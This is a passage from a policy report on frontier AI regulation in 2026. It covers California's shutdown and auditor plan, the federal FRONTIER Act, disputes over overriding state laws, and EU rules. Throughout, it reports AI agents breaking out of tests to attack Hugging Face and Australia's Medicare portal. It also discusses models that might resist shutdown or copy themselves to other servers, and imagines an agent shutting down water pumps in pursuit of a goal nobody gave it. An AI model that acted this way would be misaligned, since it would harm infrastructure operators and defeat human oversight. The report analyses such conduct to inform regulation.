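If nobody was hurt, whether a blackout meets the threshold could depend on what counts as property. Suppose four million Californians lose power for a day. California's roughly 39 million people produce about $4 trillion a year, or about $280 each per day, so the lost output could reach $1.1 billion. If only physical property counts, the total might be far smaller. If 1.4 million households each threw away $100 worth of food, the loss would be $140 million, plus any damaged equipment. The wording fits spoiled food and burnt-out transformers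 better than a day's lost sales, so this blackout could easily fall below the threshold.

A developer normally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. A blackout that left hospitals on emergency generators should meet that test, if it qualified as a critical safety incident.

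### The audit laws and the September order

By 10 September 2026 Newsom had signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which audit AI models for safety. Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. CalMatters pointed out that neither law requires AI companies to hire an auditor.

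Newsom's order of 18 September told officials to put both laws into practice sooner and gave them about two months to consult experts on four further changes. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists these as placing auditors inside AI companies, having auditors verify the safety documents companies already file, creating a kill switch, and adding events like the Hugging Face attack to the incidents companies must report.

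Newsom's order came six days after Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both already said they would accept such evaluators, and Newsom was asking how to make them compulsory. A legal requirement would still matter, because a company can withdraw its promise when an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

### The plan of 18 November

California's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington as a model for federal law. None of it is binding until the California Legislature passes a bill.

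#### How the shutdown power would work

The plan makes developers responsible for preparing a shutdown and for acting first. According to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, they would work with their cloud providers on ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access to a model. Independent specialists would regularly test these measures and check whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

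State officials would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The company would have to obey any order at once, but could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

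The least restrictive measure might be to disable one group of agents while everyone else kept using the model. This partly addresses the concern that a shutdown would cause a sudden outage at banks and utilities. But officials might not know in the first hour which agents were dangerous, and would then have to choose between a broad shutdown and waiting.

The power would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI discovered a week later that it was responsible. Until then, officials could not have known which company to send an order to. Better monitoring inside AI companies would have been more useful, because it might have revealed the attack while it was under way.

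Open-weight models are a further problem because the developer cannot shut down copies that other people run. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers are hard to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort. The proposal is most useful when a company has noticed a danger on its own machines but is slow to act, perhaps because stopping would cost it money.

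#### Licensed auditors

Auditors would turn the state's safety standards into tests, assess models throughout training and use, and give regulators unredacted findings. California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the plan would also place independent safety monitors inside AI laboratories.

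Licensing alone would not remove an auditor's interest in pleasing its clients. Rif Saurous of METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage investments the banks were selling.

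The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose, according to CalMatters. Auditors would then face considerably less pressure to report favorably, since they would not lose a client over a bad report. But the state would need officials who could tell which auditors were competent to assess which models, and few people have that knowledge.

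#### From 15 days to 48 hours

Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent catastrophic risk. If such rules had covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a report would have been due by 22 July under the 48-hour deadline, or by 4 August under the 15-day one. A 48-hour deadline is not extreme, since US banks already have a 36-hour one.

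A wider definition of a reportable incident would probably make more difference than the shorter deadline. SB 53's 15-day deadline was irrelevant to the Hugging Face break-in if the company had no duty to report it. The deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a shorter one would not have helped with the breaches that Anthropic was slow to notice.

#### Limits on AI that builds AI

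The plan would also let California limit recursive self-improvement. According to La Nación, the report does not recommend using that power yet. For now, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devoted to automated AI research. This would give officials better evidence of how close companies are to automating that research than the companies' own statements.

### The lawsuit and the next governor

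The same week Newsom released his plan, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that California was suing OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, he alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced AI models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

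The suit could affect other AI developers because it concerns OpenAI's conduct during testing, not a failure to file a report. If Bonta wins, developers may have to take more care even over incidents below SB 53's thresholds. If he loses because existing law doesn't cover such conduct, legislators will have a stronger argument for a new law.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He has said that California's frontier AI law was the country's first but is not yet its strongest. Wiener, who wrote both of the main bills, won a seat in Congress in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to guide a new one through the legislature.

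Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. Amodei's warning about a botnet concerned the period up to September 2027, so even a bill passed quickly might take effect too late to address it. Newsom had raised the idea of a special session in September, which could have produced a law sooner.

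### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and later approved amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee AI developers. This could help address fears about finance, since the same department will receive information from AI companies and from many of the firms that depend on them.

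| Measure | Who is covered | Outside audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest, most expensive models | Every year | 72 hours | Never, vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Not required | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
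| New York RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Not required | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| California's November plan | Large frontier developers | Required, by licensed auditors | 48 hours, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risk | Needs legislation |

Illinois has a frontier AI law as well, Senate Bill 315. CalMatters describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to SB 53.

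Even similar laws can differ in ways that matter during an emergency. A company that identifies a reportable incident will have 72 hours to tell New York but can wait 15 days to tell California. If the company reports to both states at once, Californians will in practice benefit from New York's shorter deadline too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may look small but have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

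### Other governors: AI models and data centres

Governors have acted on AI models and on data centres in the same months, and sometimes for the same voters, but the measures address different problems. A rule on AI models might reduce the chance of an AI agent breaking into a power company. Data centre rules might protect residents' electricity bills or keep a new building from overloading the grid, but they would not make the models running there safer.

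#### Measures on AI models

Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, published an open letter on 14 September asking Congress for a national framework for frontier AI. He wanted companies to report safety incidents, protect employees who raised concerns and accept independent evaluations, according to Rascon, in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He also asked Washington to stop sales of necessary components to China. He called the Hugging Face incident very concerning but said he wasn't asking for a moratorium.

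By early October, the governors of Maryland, California, Illinois (JB Pritzker), Oregon and Virginia (Abigail Spanberger) had all, within about a month, issued executive orders or taken other steps to create standards for AI, according to CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (Curi, 2026) described Democrats with presidential ambitions as seizing on public alarm about AI. Ambition may explain some of the timing, but Cox was asking for much the same things as Newsom while disagreeing with his own party's president.

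#### Measures on data centres

Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, signed an order in September setting new rules for data centres. He also asked legislators to repeal a data-centre tax exemption that predated his time in office. In February 2026, Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks for data centres. The same month, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania proposed standards under which developers would supply their own power or pay for the new power generation they needed.

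Greg Abbott of Texas and Cox both restricted data centre development, CBS News reported. In 2025 Abbott had signed a law that lets the grid operator cut power to large new data centres when the state is about to run short of electricity. The law protects the grid, though people called it a "kill switch" too. It would do little to stop a dangerous AI model, because the model could be running in several states at once and its data centre might have backup generators.

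States have far more power over data centres than over AI models. A governor can influence local taxes, land use and electricity connections, and a data centre can't move once it has opened. The developer of an AI model may be in California, its servers in Virginia and its users everywhere. Most governors can therefore respond to worried voters more easily with a rule about data centres, even if some of those voters are more afraid of rogue agents.

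### The governors' joint principles

The National Governors Association represents the governors of the states and territories. On 22 November, its Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance published principles for regulating AI. Moore and Cox led the council with Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, and Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat. The association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) says the principles should help states build a shared approach and inform the incoming Congress.

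Under the governors' main proposal, the federal government would deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would govern how people and organisations use it, and protect workers, consumers and children. The governors also wanted the federal government to lead on national security and infrastructure, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

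*‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the other principles. Policies should encourage innovation as well as protect the public, and workers who face disruption should get help. Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly. Federal and state rules should not duplicate or contradict each other, or favour large companies over small ones. The council also called for independent safety reviews of advanced models and for developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents.

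Under that division, the federal government would be responsible for most of what California has proposed, because the state's shutdown power, its auditors inside laboratories and its limits on self-improving AI all concern how companies build frontier models. But the governors also warned Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, which one federal proposal would do for laws on AI development.

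The line between development and use is also hard to draw. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so it would be a federal matter. But suppose a water company in Utah uses an agent to manage its pumps, and the agent shuts them down while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Because the accident happened in use, it would be Utah's responsibility, but the fault may lie in training done in another state. Utah could make the water company keep manual controls, and the federal government could make the developer fix the model. Both would need the same incident report, and the principles do not specify who would receive it first.

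### What the governors said they don't know

According to a social media post reproduced by Townhall, the four governors who led the council didn't think government understood AI well enough to regulate it. The post is a second-hand summary, but it fits what two of them had said earlier. Cox acknowledged that government often gets such things wrong, although he still wanted it to have a say. Moore called parts of his own 2024 order on AI "antiquated now".

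Their admission is a reason both to use outside specialists, as California's plan does, and to be cautious about the plan's emergency powers. An official might have a few hours to decide whether the evidence of an imminent catastrophe was compelling, while the company that best understood the model insisted the model was safe. Licensed auditors already working in the laboratory could give a second opinion. Without them, the official would have to choose between trusting the company and shutting down a system she didn't understand.

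## What the White House, Congress and other governments have done

The governors wanted the federal government to take responsibility for the risks in how companies build frontier models. By early December 2026, it had a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, several investigations and a bill that neither house of Congress had voted on.

### Why the Trump administration opposes stricter rules

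President Trump has often argued that onerous regulation would slow innovation and give America's enemies an advantage, according to Townhall (2026). He also objects to states making their own rules. In November 2025 he said that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump dismissed the warnings as a "HOAX" and called himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs", according to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News. He privately worried that public hysteria could jolt the stock market, which gave him an economic reason to play down the danger.

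The argument about China is reasonable up to a point, because Chinese developers might overtake American ones if only the Americans slowed down. But the administration has not applied it consistently. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Supporters say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Even so, several hundred thousand chips would probably help Chinese developers more than a duty to report accidents would slow American ones.

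Trump responded to the November outages by saying "It's life" and suggested that big, valuable companies have to deal with such problems, the Los Angeles Times reported. He had a point, because the known causes were ordinary faults, but he gave worried people no reason to believe this. Even his former press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration should be more open about what it knew, to "really calm the temperature".

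### Pressure on the states

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

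In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to override those laws.

As EPIC says, a president can't repeal a state law by order, but he can make it harder for the state to keep. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act in court, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled. Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, and the 2024 act dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not with infrastructure.

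The administration's tone changed somewhat in the spring. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), legal scholar Charlie Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in officials' statements and actions after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. Around the start of June, Trump issued an order on voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

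### The accord of 29 September

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

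These measures could do some good. An auditor might notice that a company lets test agents reach the internet without anyone's approval, and a board committee could order the company to stop. But the accord includes no fine for a company that ignores the auditor, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

All the signatories except xAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, including testing by outside experts before release. Those commitments did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, several of which happened during tests, so there is reason for caution about the new promises.

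On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he knows how companies behave towards auditors. His intelligence job should also help him recognise a foreign attack. But neither job required him to judge whether an AI model is safe, so he will depend heavily on technical advisers.

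### The channel with China

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Axios described the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

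Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network. Officials in Beijing might well think the US government was attacking. The US government could calm them by promptly explaining what had happened, but only if it knew. OpenAI needed about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and even then no federal law required it to tell the government. The channel would therefore be much more useful if developers had to report such incidents to their own governments.

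### Federal investigations

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

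In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over that break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senators can demand documents and question executives in public, but they can't fine a company.

On 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, warned that misuse of AI was a growing risk to national and economic security. The Los Angeles Times reported that researchers had got around chatbots' safety features in ways that could help people plan attacks, including on the power grid. The voluntary accord does little to stop people from misusing open-weight models from companies that didn't sign.

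More investigations are likely in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress and therefore its committees. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked about how many subpoenas there would be.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

#### One bill or two

On 4 June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It covered safety rules for frontier models, as well as research, fraud, school lessons and job training.

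The original bill might have had to pass through eight committees, so its sponsors split it up. Eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House science committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a vote in December.

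The FRONTIER Act is the safety part of the Great American AI Act, and people often use the two names interchangeably. This has caused confusion about how long the federal rules would override state ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that at a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised a three-year override in the "Frontier AI Act". But the three-year limit comes from the June draft. The override in the text of H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) has no end date.

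#### What developers would have to do

The FRONTIER Act groups developers by their revenue and spending over the previous three years. Developers in higher groups have the duties of the groups below them, plus additional ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
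| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed verification organisation assess its safety measures continually and report at least every six months |

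A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verification organisations. A company that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Filing one report 30 days late, for example, could lead to a penalty of up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

#### Which harms would count

The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53, including $1 billion in property losses. But its list of critical safety incidents is much broader, and includes "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt.

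Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened, or within 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this rule. But the act doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that an agent had merely followed a badly written instruction.

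Unlike SB 53, the federal bill counts expert help with a "cyber weapon" as a possible source of catastrophic risk if the help isn't publicly available. It could therefore cover a criminal's use of a model to attack a power company, even if he supervised the model at every step.

The bill does much less about financial markets. Its definition of property excludes "the loss of value of equity", so if similar AI trading programs all sold at once and wiped $1 trillion off share prices, that loss wouldn't count towards the $1 billion threshold. The theft of more than $1 billion from a bank by an AI agent acting without human supervision would count. The exclusion means developers don't have to treat every market fall as a catastrophe, but it leaves the danger of similar programs selling together entirely to financial regulators.

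#### A federal kill switch

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover the model's training, its release, the developer's own use of it, and any later modified versions. Anyone who violated an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

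Suppose the secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March. The developer could request a hearing by 11 March, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. Without a final order, the suspension would end by 15 April. Before a final order, courts could review the suspension only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it on new findings, and a court could set it aside.

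This gives the government more power than California's plan, under which a company could ask a court to suspend an emergency order at once. The delay could stop a judge with no technical training from releasing a dangerous model within hours, but it could also let a mistaken official keep a safe model switched off for about six weeks.

The secretary could limit an order to particular users or uses, which would reduce the harm to hospitals and banks that relied on the model. However, the bill doesn't require him to find out which ones do.

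No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds by any other route. This would stop a president from using a vague emergency power to shut down a disfavoured company's model. It would also leave the decision to one political appointee. However, a licensed verification organisation that found an imminent danger would have to refer the danger to the appointee within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

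#### How the proposal has changed

On 19 November Trahan outlined a stronger version that would override state laws only where they were weaker than the federal one ("floor preemption"). It would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that it would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

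The table's details about the June draft come mainly from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those on how companies develop AI models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Only those weaker than the federal law |
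| Length of the override | Three years unless renewed | No end date | Full text not yet published |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Full text not yet published |
| Outside checks | Every six months for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly for large developers, continual for very large ones | Expanded |

#### Status in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to the House energy and commerce committee, and the science committee is also responsible for parts of it. Obernolte said on 22 November that "we actually could get this done this year". But Lau and colleagues reported that by 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

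The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire. A new version would have better prospects in the House, where Democrats will have at least 259 seats, than in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there to overcome delaying tactics, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

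None of the three speakers at the 1 December panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. One represented technology companies, one a privacy group and one a state legislature, so they were unlikely to share a bias towards that forecast.

### A single national rule, or fifty

#### The case for overriding state laws

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks "don't stop at state lines". This is particularly true of infrastructure, because an agent that a company is testing in California can attack a pipeline operator in Texas. Only the federal government can regulate the developer on behalf of everyone who might be harmed.

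AI companies rarely build a separate model for each state, so California's rules can end up governing a product used everywhere, including in states like Ohio, whose voters have no say in California's laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that one state's law could become national policy in practice.

Companies mostly complain about the cost of complying with different state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said conflicting requirements could drive smaller businesses out of some states. His trade group estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, based on the group's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*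 (2026).

The same group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of them in place, because few state AI laws concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. States could still, for example, regulate how people use AI and protect children. A company burdened by the 131 laws would therefore get much less relief from the bill than the "patchwork" argument suggests.

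#### The case against

Critics answer that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the override from the Great American AI Act, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would limit what they could do while AI was advancing quickly, and Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI".

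Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said state lawmakers had been a "backstop" while Congress stalled on regulating technology (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). His group considered the July bill an improvement but wanted important changes (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)). Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal plan yet for frontier AI, but that it would do more harm than good because of its override of state laws.

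The timing of the rules is a more practical problem. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on 31 December 2026, states would immediately lose the power to enforce their rules, but the Commerce Department would have until 29 June 2027 to set up its system for receiving incident reports. Developers might therefore not have to report a dangerous incident to anyone for up to six months. Companies could also take until the end of 2027 to publish safety plans.

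The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside audits of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. This change would be easy to make and would cost companies little, since they already have to comply with SB 53.

#### Would a federal minimum settle the dispute?

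Under Trahan's floor preemption, Congress could protect people in states without AI safety laws, and California could still go further. Companies would probably dislike it because rules would still differ between states.

It could also be hard to tell which law is stricter. For example, a state might give developers 48 hours to report an incident but count only incidents that injured somebody, while the federal law might give them 72 hours but include harmless escapes. The state law would then have a stricter deadline but a narrower scope, and a court might have to decide which parts of it survived.

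Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested another approach, "reverse federalism", in which enough states pass similar laws to give companies something close to a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over Illinois's law, so they can accept at least some state rules. But similar laws can still diverge, as when Illinois requires yearly independent audits from 2028 while SB 53 requires none.

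### Disagreements within the parties

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. Almost every Republican senator voted against the ban, even though Trump wanted to stop state regulation. A later attempt to pass a ban through the annual defence bill also failed.

Hawley had proposed stricter federal rules before the break-ins. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill mentions loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure.

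Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also rejects the administration's approach. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. He has campaigned against overriding state AI laws, partly because he distrusts the technology companies that want them overridden.

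In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, called for a national pause on building data centres. After the November elections, he treated local votes against data centres as a reason for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute. His concerns include jobs and the power of billionaires as well as safety.

These men distrust the AI companies, but their proposals would have quite different effects. A ban on new data centres would slow the growth of computing power without making today's models safer. Hawley's tests might catch a model that could attack a power company, but would not lower electricity bills. Bannon's ban could allow models well short of superintelligence, and such models can already break into company networks.

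Democrats disagree too. Progressives opposed Trahan's deal with Obernolte, but two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, co-sponsored the bill. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect step that could actually become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

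Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat from Washington state, has proposed much stricter rules. AI companies would need a federal charter, and Congress would have to approve charters for those worth $1 billion or more. Inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. Companies could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both. This restriction would break up several of the largest AI businesses, so the proposal is unlikely to attract many Republicans.

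In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran became co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. When an AI system fails or is compromised, caucus members plan to ask their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and inform Congress. Such a group could have been useful during the November outages, when even members of Congress complained that they weren't being told everything.

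### AI in the November elections

#### Candidates

Some candidates campaigned on the fear of AI itself. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator seeking re-election in Georgia, said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and seek an international treaty on AI. In Michigan's Senate race, the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, called AI an existential risk and wanted to halt frontier research. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, also called for a slowdown.

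Many local candidates preferred to talk about data centres. Cait Conley, a Democrat running for the House in New York, won cheers at a rally in September for promising to ban them, but nobody there directly mentioned the dangers of AI itself.

The threat of spending by AI companies may have discouraged some candidates from saying more. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, lost a congressional primary in the summer after AI companies spent millions to defeat him. An AP report carried by Boston 25 News said that some campaigns feared similar spending. Data centres were safer to criticise because complaints about them were local and popular.

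#### Ballot measures on data centres

Voters in a number of places approved restrictions on data centres. Campaigners noted that the vast majority of such measures had passed, but the Cato Institute warned against reading too much into this. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio. The successful measures also varied widely, from outright bans and temporary pauses to zoning rules and requirements for official approval.

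Cato generally opposes regulation of AI, so it has a reason to play down the results. But its point is sound, because 21 votes in one state are much weaker evidence about the country than 21 votes in different states would be. A resident who votes for a zoning rule also might welcome the same building a few miles away.

According to CBS News exit polls, most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats, but most Republicans opposed having one too.

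In September, before the votes, Bores called the backlash against data centres "the first time that AI is meeting democracy" and said people were channelling all their worries about AI into it. This is plausible for some voters, since they had no ballot measure on losing control of AI. But few opponents of data centres mentioned distrust of AI when surveyed about their reasons.

The results will influence policy anyway, because politicians act on what they believe voters meant. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, was already planning a bill to help communities negotiate with data centre developers.

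### What other governments have done about infrastructure

#### Australia

Australia opened an inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into its Medicare portal. It was investigating how a foreign company's AI had breached a government service, unlike the United States after the Hugging Face attack.

Australian law already lets the government give orders to the owners of critical infrastructure during a serious cyberattack, such as telling an electricity company to disconnect a damaged system. But this power mainly applies to the victims of an attack. To prevent the next one, Australia would need OpenAI's records and cooperation, and it has less influence over the company than California does.

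#### The European Union

The European Union (EU) has the most direct powers over frontier models of any government discussed here. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

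Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, require it to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or recall it. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission could also fine a developer from August 2026, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU requires developers of some AI models to report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models gives companies that sign it two days to report such a disruption and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even a large blackout might not count as irreversible if it ended the next morning, so it could fall outside the two-day rule.

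The EU has also delayed a rule aimed directly at infrastructure. The AI Act treats AI as "high-risk" when it helps keep power, water, gas or road traffic systems safe, and sets standards for its accuracy, security and human supervision. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed these duties until December 2027, and some other high-risk duties until August 2028. A European water company will therefore wait more than a year for legal assurance that the AI it buys to manage its pumps meets those standards.

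#### The United Kingdom

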